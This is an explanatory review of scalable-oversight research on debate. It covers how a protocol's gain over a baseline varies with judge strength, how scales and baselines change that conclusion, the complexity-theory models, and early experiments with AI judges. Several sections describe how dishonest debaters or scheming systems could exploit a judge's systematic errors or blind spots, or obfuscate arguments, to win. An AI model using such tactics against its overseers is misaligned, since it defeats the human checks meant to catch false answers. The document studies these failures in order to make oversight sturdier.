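# Does Debate Help More or Less as the Judge Gets Stronger? Judge Strength and Protocol Design in Scalable Oversight

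## What would it mean for a protocol's advantage to grow or shrink with the judge?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot check alone. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments, where a reader who does not understand the science has no good way to reward the system for getting it right. Much current training depends on such rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training steers the model towards outputs that score well. If the people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

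Some approaches to scalable oversight use strong AI systems to help the judge, the person or model doing the checking. The judge is usually weaker than the systems it oversees. A protocol is the set of rules by which those systems present arguments to the judge. The best-known protocol is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Judges vary a great deal in ability, and AI judges improve with every generation of models, so it matters whether a good protocol can make up for a weak judge or helps only a good one.

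Suppose the question is whether a short computer program sorts every list of numbers correctly. It does not. It drops duplicates, so the list 3, 3, 1 comes out as 1, 3. The judge could reach an answer in several ways:

- In direct answering, the judge reads the program and decides alone. This is the basic baseline.
- In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers. The one arguing "no" can hand the judge the list 3, 3, 1 and invite it to trace the steps.
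- In assigned consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer that the experimenter gave it, which is wrong half the time. A consultant with the answer "yes" will dwell on how well the program handles negative numbers, and nobody will bring up duplicates.
- In open consultancy, the single system argues for whichever answer it chose itself.
- In proposer-critic debate, one system proposes an answer and a second agrees or disagrees with it before the judge decides.

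Debate rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) traces to Irving's team. In the sorting example, one short list refutes the lie. Consultancy has no second system to supply that list. It is also the more familiar arrangement, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

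### Protocol gain as a function of judge strength

Let *s* be the judge's strength, meaning its accuracy on the task without help. Write A_P(s) for the accuracy of a judge of strength *s* under protocol P, and A_B(s) for its accuracy under some baseline B. The protocol gain is the difference:

G(s) = A_P(s) − A_B(s)

With direct answering as the baseline, A_B(s) is *s*. Three patterns are of interest when comparing a weaker judge s₁ with a stronger judge s₂.

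- Complements: G(s₂) > G(s₁). The stronger judge gets more out of the protocol.
- Substitutes: G(s₂) < G(s₁). The protocol does most for the judge who needs it most.
- Threshold: G(s) = 0 for every *s* below some level s*, and G(s) > 0 from s* upwards.

The first two terms come from economics, and as in economics the relation is symmetric. Rearranging the condition for complements gives A_P(s₂) − A_P(s₁) > A_B(s₂) − A_B(s₁), so replacing the weak judge with the strong one helps more under the protocol than under the baseline. Thresholds can also apply to the protocol. If the judge cannot see the program and the rules forbid the debaters to quote it, improving the judge adds nothing until the protocol improves.

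These patterns can also occur one after another on the same curve. Debate might do nothing for a very weak judge, a lot for a middling one and little for one that is nearly always right. An experiment with two judges would show complements or substitutes depending on which two it included, so it takes at least three judges to see the curve's shape.

### The same result on three scales

Suppose a weaker judge scores 60% alone and 70% with debate, while a stronger judge scores 80% alone and 88% with debate.

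| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy with debate | 70% | 88% |
| Gain in percentage points | 10 | 8 |
| Share of errors removed | 25% | 40% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Debate's gain shrinks from 10 percentage points for the weaker judge to 8 for the stronger one, so on that measure debate and judge strength are substitutes. They are complements if the gain is measured as the share of errors removed. Debate removed 10 of the weaker judge's 40 errors per hundred questions, or 25%, and 8 of the stronger judge's 20, or 40%. The physicist Richard Hake used the same ratio, actual gain over the largest possible gain, to compare 62 introductory physics courses whose students began at different levels.

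Log-odds lead to the same conclusion as the error share. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they are 1.5 to 1 at 60% and about 2.33 to 1 at 70%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Unlike accuracy, they have no upper limit, so they help with ceiling effects, where a gain looks small because the judge was already near the top of the scale. Suppose debate added 0.44 in log-odds for every judge. A judge who guesses at 50% would rise to about 61%, a gain of 11 points. A judge at 80% would gain 6 points, and a judge at 95% fewer than 2. The gain in points would fall steadily although the gain in log-odds was the same. Measured in points, debate will therefore reliably look like a substitute for judge strength when strong judges are given easy questions.

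The error share, by contrast, can make a small gain look large. Going from 95% to 97.5% accuracy halves the errors, but on a test of 128 questions that is about three more correct answers.

Psychologists have long known about this problem. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that when response probability is the measure, a difference between two differences means little until the researcher specifies how probability maps onto the underlying quantity of interest. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, restate the result that some rescaling removes the interaction if the lines on the graph do not cross. A crossing survives any order-preserving rescaling, as *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains, because the order of the values stays the same. So if debate helps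 one judge and hurts another, it does so on every such scale. The same is true of a true threshold, since a gain of exactly zero is zero on any scale.

In the many cases in between, the choice of scale has to depend on the purpose. If the judge's verdicts will become training labels and every wrong label does equal harm, points are the right unit, and in the example debate prevents more wrong labels with the weaker judge. If the question is how much better the judge distinguishes true from false, log-odds are a closer measure. Researchers who test whether two drugs reinforce each other face the same choice. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for bounded outcomes, and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. That seems like good advice for oversight experiments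 too.

### Which baseline?

The gain also depends on what the protocol has to beat. Michael and colleagues introduced assigned consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a single unreliable expert tries to persuade someone who cannot check. The experimenter runs it for both answers, so the accuracy of consultancy is an average:

½ × (accuracy when the consultant is right + accuracy when the consultant is wrong)

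That formula follows the definition in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% when the consultant argues for the correct answer and 0% when it argues for the wrong one. That averages to 50%, even if the same judge would have scored 60% alone. Debate could leave that judge at 60%, no better than judging alone, and still beat consultancy by 10 points. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

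The choice of baseline affects how debate's advantage changes with judge strength even more than it affects the size of the advantage. Take the two judges from the table and suppose that both believe whatever a consultant argues. Under assigned consultancy both score 50%, so debate's advantage is 20 points for the weaker judge and 38 for the stronger. Under open consultancy with a consultant that picks the right answer 85% of the time, both score 85%, and debate's advantage goes from −15 to +3. The advantage over direct answering fell from 10 to 8. The debates are the same in all three comparisons, but the baselines improve at different rates as the judge gets stronger. Direct-answering accuracy rises point for point with judge strength, by definition, while a judge who always defers to the consultant is no more accurate for being stronger.

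Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued for a tougher comparison. In Roger's protocol, the AI system picks a side and writes a justification, and its reward in training is the probability that the judge then gives to that side. On new questions, the system's pick is the final answer and the judge is not used. The post considers systems that may be scheming, that is, secretly working against their overseers, and argues that the reward addresses the risk of letting them choose. Let c_c be the convincingness of the best case for the correct answer and c_i that of the best case for the incorrect one. A system that knows both numbers and wants the reward will argue for the truth exactly when c_c > c_i. Assigned consultancy needs the same condition to do better than a coin toss, so letting the system choose does little harm. When the two cases are equally convincing, however, a hostile system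 can pick the wrong side without losing reward, while assigned consultancy still gets half the questions right.

Roger also gives a toy model in which open consultancy beats debate. Suppose the correct side is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions are so noisy that this advantage hardly shows on any one question. In a debate, the judge compares two noisy reactions, so its accuracy is near 50%. An open consultant has to choose a side before it knows how the judge will react, so its best strategy is to always argue for the correct side, which is more convincing on average. A noisy judge is weak in one sense, and in this model that weakness hurts debate but not open consultancy.

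The model assumes that putting two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either one is. Khan, who led the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, objected to this assumption. A consultant can write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who reads only one of them may accept it. In debate, comparing the two cases helps the judge. Roger granted that debate will probably do better with very capable systems, in large part because the interplay of arguments matters, but thought that only experiments could show when and for which tasks it starts to matter. Their remaining disagreement is about whether a judge who hears one side at a time leans towards the truth at all, which probably depends on the judge.

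One of the researchers behind the original consultancy experiments defended assigned consultancy in a reply to Roger, saying that the 50/50 rule was there to make accuracies comparable. If an AI system is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, and differences between protocols become hard to see. The researcher added that nobody intended assigned consultancy for actual use, and that the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the system also chooses its side.

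"Open consultancy" now has two meanings. Roger's version includes training, which he regards as what makes the baseline strong. Kenton and colleagues did no training. They kept the assigned consultancies in which the consultant's answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out this difference in *Confirmation bias* and argue that any protocol should have to beat simple deference to the model under evaluation.

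*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses untrained open consultancy as its main baseline because that protocol differs from proposer-critic debate only in lacking a critic, and it forces nobody to defend a falsehood. The paper also includes a weaker baseline in which the judge sees the proposed answer with no argument. A judge who grades proposed answers can do well by approving everything. If 70 of 100 answers are right, such a judge is 70% accurate. The paper therefore reports macro-F1, which averages separate scores for the correct and incorrect answers. In this example, approving everything scores 0.82 on the correct answers and zero on the incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41.

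Direct answering is the natural first comparison for a question about judge strength, because it is how strength is measured. But to be worth running, a protocol has to beat deference and open consultancy, not just direct answering.

### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that comparing protocols by judge accuracy is misconceived. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly pick right answers (over 90% of the time in the paper's quick test on school mathematics), so OpenTrust would outscore any protocol with a weak judge and a strong AI system, even though it involves no oversight.

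Their alternative is the agent score difference, or ASD, which compares what the AI system would earn by arguing for the truth with what it would earn by arguing for the falsehood:

ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥

Here p⊤ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and p⊥ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that answer. These come from separate runs, so they need not sum to 1. If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so ASD is correctly zero.

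ASD removes the need to guess how often a consultant would lie, but its results still depend on the choice of scale. In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, the two runs are the same, so p⊥ = 1 − p⊤ and ASD is the log-odds of the true answer. The same holds for a judge who answers alone. For their results, however, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which measure squared error, to avoid infinities. That version of ASD equals 2(p⊤ − p⊥), which is linear in percentage points. Suppose the accuracies in the table above are the judge's probabilities. As the judge gets stronger, debate's improvement over direct answering then rises from 0.44 to 0.61 with logarithms, which makes debate and judge strength complements, but falls from 0.40 to 0.32 with Brier scores, which makes them substitutes.

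It also depends on current models lying convincingly when asked, as its designers acknowledge. Their demonstration used only 100 questions and one judge model, but assigned consultancy scored well below the judge working alone, which adds to the doubts about that protocol as a baseline.

### Who gets stronger?

"Stronger" can apply to the judge, to the debaters or to both, and experiments on one of these often get cited for another.

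Improving the judge while keeping the debaters fixed directly tests whether debate helps more or less as the judge gets stronger. Kenton and colleagues did this in their main experiments, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models of different ability as judges. As the judge improves, the gap between judge and debaters narrows. When the judge is the same model as the debaters, it is no longer the weaker party, so the result has little bearing on oversight.

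Improving the debaters while the judge stays fixed widens the capability gap between them. Khan and colleagues did this both by changing models and by best-of-N sampling, in which a model drafts several arguments and a second model selects the most persuasive. An upward slope in such an experiment is encouraging for debate, but it shows only how one judge responds to better arguments. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues confused stronger debaters with stronger judges in a figure caption, which describes an effect "for more capable judges" although GPT-4o mini was the judge in every run and only the debaters changed.

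Improving the judge and the debaters together is closest to what happens when a lab replaces last year's models with this year's. The gap in ability between them may then stay the same, widen or narrow, and if the protocol's advantage grows, the cause could be the stronger judge or the stronger debaters.

### Hidden documents and hard reasoning

Experimenters can grade a judge only on questions with known answers, so they use such questions and make the judge the weaker party in one of two ways.

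With an information gap, the judge lacks a document that the debaters can read. In the sorting example, the judge would see only the lines of the program that the debaters chose to quote. Michael and colleagues used this setup with questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Debaters could reveal short verbatim excerpts, at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. With a capability gap, the judge sees everything the debaters see but reasons less well or knows less. It would have the whole sorting program but could not work out what happens to duplicates. Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of task because they expect superhuman AI to differ from people in the long run in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues added a variant in which only the AI systems had a calculator.

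The two gaps behave differently as the judge improves. Under an information gap, even a strong judge may have to guess without help. Judges of the science-fiction debates began with estimates between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases, and a brilliant judge would have been guessing too. Direct answering on such a task therefore stays near 50% however strong the judge becomes, so it cannot measure judge strength. Khan and colleagues instead bracket their judges between a "naive" judge who sees only the question and an "expert" judge who has the full text, and the expert's score distinguishes strong judges from weak ones. Because direct answering stays flat, the gain from debate grows almost automatically if stronger judges are even slightly better at weighing a debate, which makes debate and judge strength look like complements. Under a capability gap, direct answering improves with the judge, so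 the gain in percentage points grows only if accuracy under debate improves faster.

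## What do formal models of debate predict about weak and strong judges?

Complexity theorists have modelled debate since it was first proposed. In their models, the judge is a computer program with a strict time limit, and the debaters are much more powerful programs. The theorists prove which questions the judge will get right if the debaters play well. Taken at face value, the theorems predict that debate gives a perfect score to every judge who can settle one small final question. Among judges who meet that threshold, debate substitutes for strength, so the weakest gain the most. These predictions change considerably if the judge can make mistakes.

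### What a limited judge can check

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) models the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. How much this judge can settle depends on the help it gets.

- Alone, it can answer the questions in the class P, which are the ones a computer can solve in polynomial time.
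- With one adviser, it can handle NP, the questions where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, even if the proof is hard to find. Whether a giant sudoku has a solution is such a question. The adviser supplies a completed grid, and the judge checks the rows, columns and boxes.
- With two debaters who play perfectly, it can handle PSPACE, the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Whether the first player can force a win in a long board game is typical. The reason is the whole tree of moves and replies, which is far too big to show anyone, but the debaters can play one game and the judge can count the score.

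Computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P and PSPACE larger still, though nobody has proved it.

The paper's example of counting primes shows how a debate can settle a question too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to about a billion. Alice, the first debater, gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts is false too, and Bob, the second debater, points to a false one. They repeat this on that half, and after 30 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to add and subtract, then decide whether that number is prime.

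A judge who could count the primes among a thousand numbers unaided would finish ten rounds earlier than one who can only test a single number, but would reach the same verdict. Under optimal play, then, judges who answer such questions correctly 55% and 70% of the time alone would both reach 100% with debate, gaining 45 and 30 percentage points. The theorem guarantees nothing for a judge who cannot test one number for primality. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Askell (2019) with the general idea that debate usefully amplifies judges only once they meet a minimum level of capability.

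Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies. They do not expect real training to produce perfect players, and they treat the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie as empirical.

One adviser is also more useful than the list suggests. If the judge can ask random follow-up questions, a single adviser can convince it of anything in PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why debate is still useful. The single-adviser theorem needs a precise mathematical definition of the task, and it fails when the computation includes calls to a black box, which gives answers but can't be inspected. Human judgment is a black box in this sense. Competition between two debaters makes efficient checking possible again, although *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for ways to do it with one adviser.

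### What the honest debater must be able to do

The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into sub-claims so difficult that the honest debater cannot find the false one, even if both know a false one exists. Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it appeared in experiments. A somewhat better judge helps little, because the judge relies on the honest debater to point out the flaw.

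The 2023 paper avoids the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the entire argument. The honest debater can then win against an opponent with unlimited computing while using only a polynomial amount itself, not much more than it would need to solve the problem alone. The number of human judgments stays constant as the task grows, so a person supervising an AI system that drafts contracts would read only a few sentences, however long the contract. This works only if careful people could in principle check the full argument line by line, and much useful reasoning by a system stronger than its judge may not come in that form.

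Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to zooming in on part of an argument and gave the debaters different roles. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability and does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a probability to dispute, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw that neither debater can locate, Bob can assign low probabilities to all the sub-claims, and Alice cannot show that any particular probability is unreasonable. An honest Bob needs about as much computation as Alice.

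This protocol requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not overturn the conclusion. Some correct arguments are not stable, and Alice will lose with them. The researchers accept this limitation because it makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since an honest estimator still wins against false arguments, on average over questions. Their July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

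*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with a guarantee for every individual question. For example, suppose a claim is true if most of the relevant published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so Alice must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can then pick one of the supposed supporters at random and have at least a 1/4 chance (a sixth divided by two thirds) of finding a misdescribed one. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misdescribed paper would reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let Bob win outright by showing that an argument is this sensitive.

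The process repeats inside the chosen sub-claim until the human can directly judge what remains. In the example, Bob's chance of landing on a lie after three levels is 1/64 or better, so a modest multiple of 64 runs will expose Alice. Checking everything, with 99 sub-claims per level, would take almost a million checks. If a stronger judge could settle claims one level higher up, the chance per run would rise from 1/64 to 1/16. A stronger judge can therefore substitute for debaters' effort, and each level the judge takes over cuts that effort to a quarter. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better while it treats human judgment as a black box, so further progress in theory will need assumptions about what human judgments are like.

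### How little the judge has to read

At least in theory, the judge's time is not the limiting factor. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must read, from the question and the debate transcript, to always reach the right verdict.

Suppose a computation consists of a million gates, elementary logic steps that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every gate. Bob either accepts them all or gives the number of one gate whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes about 20 bits, and then the gate's two inputs and Alice's result, which take 3 more. These 23 bits are enough to decide the computation, and doubling its size adds only one. In general, the judge needs to read at most log₂(size) + 3 bits.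 For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the length of the question. A function that depends on all *n* bits of its input needs at least about log *n*.

The model assumes a machine judge that reads these bits without error and all-powerful debaters on both sides. A human judgment in ordinary language is more complex and less precise than reading a bit. Reading so few bits also makes each error more serious. If a judge misread each bit with probability 1%, it would read all 23 correctly only about 79% of the time, and one wrong bit in the gate number would send it to a different gate, which Alice may well have filled in correctly.

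Repetition can correct independent misreadings. If a judge is right 60% of the time on each fresh look at a question, the majority verdict of 101 looks will be right about 98% of the time. But if the judge leans the wrong way on that question and is right only 40% of the time per look, the majority verdict will be wrong about 98% of the time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe, similarly expects random errors to average out over training. It treats systematic errors as the main concern and leaves open how low they must be.

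### How a rare error becomes a frequent loss

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the judge cannot be systematically wrong in the proofs about debate, because human judgments define the correct answer. If the judge can be wrong, even a very rare error can let a dishonest debater win every time. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate tests numbers perfectly, except for believing that 91 (7 × 13) is prime. On numbers drawn at random up to a billion, this judge errs once in a billion. Alice reports one prime too many and puts the extra one in the range that contains 91. Bob correctly points to the false half each time, and after 30 rounds the debate arrives at 91, which the judge rules is prime, so Alice wins.

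With one more turn, Bob could have named a factor, and the judge would only have had to multiply 7 by 13 to avoid the mistake. Here a small change to the protocol lets a weaker judge reach the right answer. The informal rule in the 2018 paper is similar, since the debate continues until one side expects that no further statement will change the judge's mind. But many mistaken beliefs have no refutation as short as 7 × 13.

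A dishonest critic can also exploit the judge's errors to defeat a true claim. Suppose Alice defends a correct computer program with an argument of 100 true steps, and Bob chooses which one to dispute. One step says that 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3 in the computer's arithmetic. This is true in most programming languages, but it looks like a mistake to anyone who hasn't seen it before, so Bob disputes it. If the judge is wrong about 1% of steps, a critic who picks at random wins 1% of the time. A critic who knows which steps the judge will misjudge wins if the argument contains at least one of them, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

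| Steps in a true argument | Bob wins if the judge is wrong on 1% of steps | Bob wins if the judge is wrong on 0.1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

The arithmetic is close to a worst case because it assumes that the errors are independent across steps, that Bob knows exactly where they are, and that Alice has no further reply. Under these assumptions, raising the judge's reliability from 99% to 99.9% increases an honest Alice's chance of winning by 9 percentage points in a 10-step argument and by 54 points in a 100-step one, so judge reliability can matter much more in longer arguments. Breaking the argument into finer steps helps only if the judge's error rate per step falls faster than the number of steps grows.

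*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a related result for a setting with no opponent to choose the steps. A person reviews one AI system's claim through a series of checks and may make a mistake on any of them. Adding checks catches more false claims but also creates more chances to reject a true one. If the person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and the AI system always answers properly, the model guarantees only a 60% chance of accepting a true claim after ten checks. If the person is correct 99% of the time, the guarantee rises to 90%.

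In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue against relying on the judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and they call urgently for solutions. In the abstract of a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) describes debaters steering arguments towards the judge's cognitive blind spots. Human debaters already do this. Michael and colleagues found that one recurring cause of wrong verdicts in their debates was a dishonest debater playing to the judge's false intuition.

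A judge's low error rate on ordinary questions is weak reassurance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains that trained debaters may put a very different distribution of questions to the judge, one that could fall almost entirely within the small fraction of ordinary questions that people get wrong. To compensate, the post proposes letting one debater, Bob, overrule the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. The other debater, Alice, can then win only with an argument that would still hold if the judge were wrong on that fraction.

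A commenter found a hard case for the rule, a dispute over whether one particular program ever stops running. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could overrule every one of them. Alice would then lose even with a true claim if she could not prove it independently. The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. The person who replied said that teams of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the method stops making progress and then lower it a little, though the person replying admitted that this "isn't amazing". In another comment, Irving pointed to a deeper difficulty. Debate is a shortcut through a huge computation made of human judgments, and if those judgments share a bias, the full computation may give a bad answer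 even without the shortcut.

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If three jurors are each wrong on 1% of steps and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03%, and the critic's win rate in the 100-step argument falls from 63% to about 3%. If all three have the same blind spots, the win rate stays at 63%. Juries can also make things worse when a misconception is popular. If each juror has a 60% chance of holding it, a majority of three gets the question wrong 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. Having jurors who make different mistakes therefore matters at least as much as having more of them. Carro and colleagues, who have since tested juries of people and of AI models, say the proposal left open how jurors should deliberate and how to weigh their confidence.

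### A toy model with a peak in the middle

The theorems have the gain jump at a threshold and then shrink. Real judges probably acquire the ability to use good arguments more gradually, and a toy model shows what that would do to the curve. It is an illustration with invented numbers. On each question, the judge hears from a critic who is right 90% of the time. With some probability, called uptake, the judge adopts the critic's answer, and otherwise it keeps its own. Accuracy with the critic is then uptake × 90% + (1 − uptake) × the judge's own accuracy, which rearranges to:

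gain = uptake × (critic accuracy − judge accuracy)

Suppose uptake rises with judge strength, because a stronger judge is better able to follow a criticism and see that it is sound.

| | Weak judge | Middling judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| Uptake | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gain in percentage points | 3.5 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Share of errors removed | 8% | 53% | 30% |
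| Gain in log-odds | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.41 |

The weak judge has the most to learn from the critic but learns almost none of it, while the strong judge learns nearly all it can but has little left to gain. Judge strength and criticism are complements between 55% and 70%, where the gain from criticism rises with judge strength, and substitutes between 70% and 85%, where it falls. The gain peaks at 70% on all three scales, so the peak does not depend on measuring in percentage points.

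The gain from debate almost has to be small for the strongest judge, because uptake cannot exceed 1 and a judge at 85% can therefore gain at most 5 points from a critic at 90%. Whether the gain rises between the weak judge and the middling one depends entirely on the assumed uptake. If all three judges had an uptake of 0.8, the gains would be 28, 16 and 4 points, shrinking as the judge got stronger. For the weak judge to gain less than the middling one, its uptake would have to be below about 0.46 while the middling judge's stayed at 0.8.

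Some evidence suggests that judges fail to use good criticism. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic puzzles that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, although the losing debater had often found the flaw in the winner's argument. Because the researchers chose only failures, we can't tell from them how often judges ignore good criticism overall. Carro and colleagues think their results and Kenton's are consistent with debate working best at an intermediate gap between judge and debaters, though they call this tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

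The toy model's most important omission is that a good judge accepts sound criticism more readily than unsound criticism. If the strong judge's mistakes are independent of the critic's, the critic will be right where the judge is wrong on 13.5% of questions, and wrong where the judge is right on 8.5%. A judge that accepted 90% of the good corrections and 30% of the bad ones would gain 9.6 points and reach 94.6%, which is more accurate than the critic. The toy model doesn't allow this. It also rules out a loss in accuracy when the critic is more accurate than the judge, but a weak judge that rejected most good corrections and accepted most bad ones could do worse than it would alone.

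The formula also fits proposer-critic debate better than debate between assigned answers, where one side is always right and "critic accuracy" has no clear meaning. It leaves out arguments that help the judge work out an answer neither system gave. It also treats uptake as a fixed property of the judge. Training rewards the critic when the judge accepts its arguments, so the critic will learn which arguments this judge accepts, possibly including ones aimed at the judge's blind spots.

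## What happened when the same debates were shown to weaker and stronger AI judges?

In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first broad test. They had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate against itself and compared how well four AI models judged the transcripts: Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Earlier work on debate between AI systems had mostly used one reading task, but this study covered nine, with 128 questions from each, and took about 5 million model calls. All four models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

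Every question had two possible answers. In five of the nine tasks, the judge and debaters saw the same material. These tasks covered general academic knowledge, common misconceptions, artificial logic puzzles, grade-school math and graduate-level science. In three more tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. One used the science-fiction stories from Michael and colleagues, another asked yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third reused the graduate-level science questions but gave the debaters an expert's explanation of the correct answer. The ninth task combined text with images, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only one of the four judges that could see the images.

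Each debate had three rounds, in which the two debaters wrote at the same time with a limit of 150 words each, for a total of about 900 words. For each turn, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive. The judge read the finished transcript and answered without writing out any reasoning. Because the debaters never heard from the judge, differences between judges under debate come only from the judging. In assigned consultancy, the judge questioned the consultant between rounds, so a weak judge that asked poor questions could also end up with a less useful transcript.

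### Debate against direct answering

Kenton and colleagues show each judge's accuracy only in charts, without printed values, so the exact size of debate's gain for each judge is not reported. Their text gives the direction of the differences and some p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two protocols worked equally well. The researchers used a 5% cut-off.

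| Judge | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden | Debate against direct answering, article hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | worse | no better |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) | better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) | better |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | worse | better |

With nothing hidden, the gain is negative for the weakest and strongest judges and positive for one of the two in between. This resembles the toy model with a peak in the middle, except that the gain is negative at both ends. Because the gain changes sign twice, no rescaling of accuracy can make it rise or fall steadily with judge strength.

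However, the peak depends on GPT-3.5 alone. Suppose a judge's answers with and without a debate differ on a fifth of the 640 questions in these five tasks. A p-value of 0.037 then corresponds to a difference in accuracy of about 3.7 percentage points, and a p-value of 0.1 to about 2.9. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which did about equally well as judges overall, could therefore have gained almost the same amount, with only one of them passing the significance cut-off. If debate had no effect on either judge's accuracy, at least one would reach 0.037 by luck about 7% of the time. The researchers conclude that these two judges show "either small or no benefit".

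The four judges also cover only two levels of strength clearly below the debaters', because GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are roughly equally strong and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters as strong as itself. Two levels are enough to suggest that a judge can be too weak for debate to help, but not to show how the gain from debate changes as judges get stronger beyond that point.

The experiment also can't separate judge strength from who built the judge. GPT-3.5 was the only judge from outside Google and the only one with a significant gain on these five tasks. A Gemini judge may gain less from a Gemini debater's arguments because the two share misconceptions. In the grade-school math task, the wrong answers also came from a Gemini model. The researchers had Gemini Pro 1.0 write 32 short programs per problem and used one that gave the wrong result. Gemini Pro 1.0 may be unusually likely to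 accept such mistakes when it is the judge.

Kenton and colleagues report that Gemini Pro 1.5, when asked directly, correctly answered 84% of the questions where no information was hidden from the judge, so it must have scored about 84% as a judge working alone. Its accuracy fell when it judged debates, and the other judges were weaker, so accepting Gemini Pro 1.5's own answers would very likely have been more accurate than relying on any judge with a debate.

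Debate beat assigned consultancy on these five tasks, which nobody had shown before outside reading comprehension. Without the underlying accuracies, we can't tell whether that advantage grew or shrank from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5.

### Debate with a hidden article

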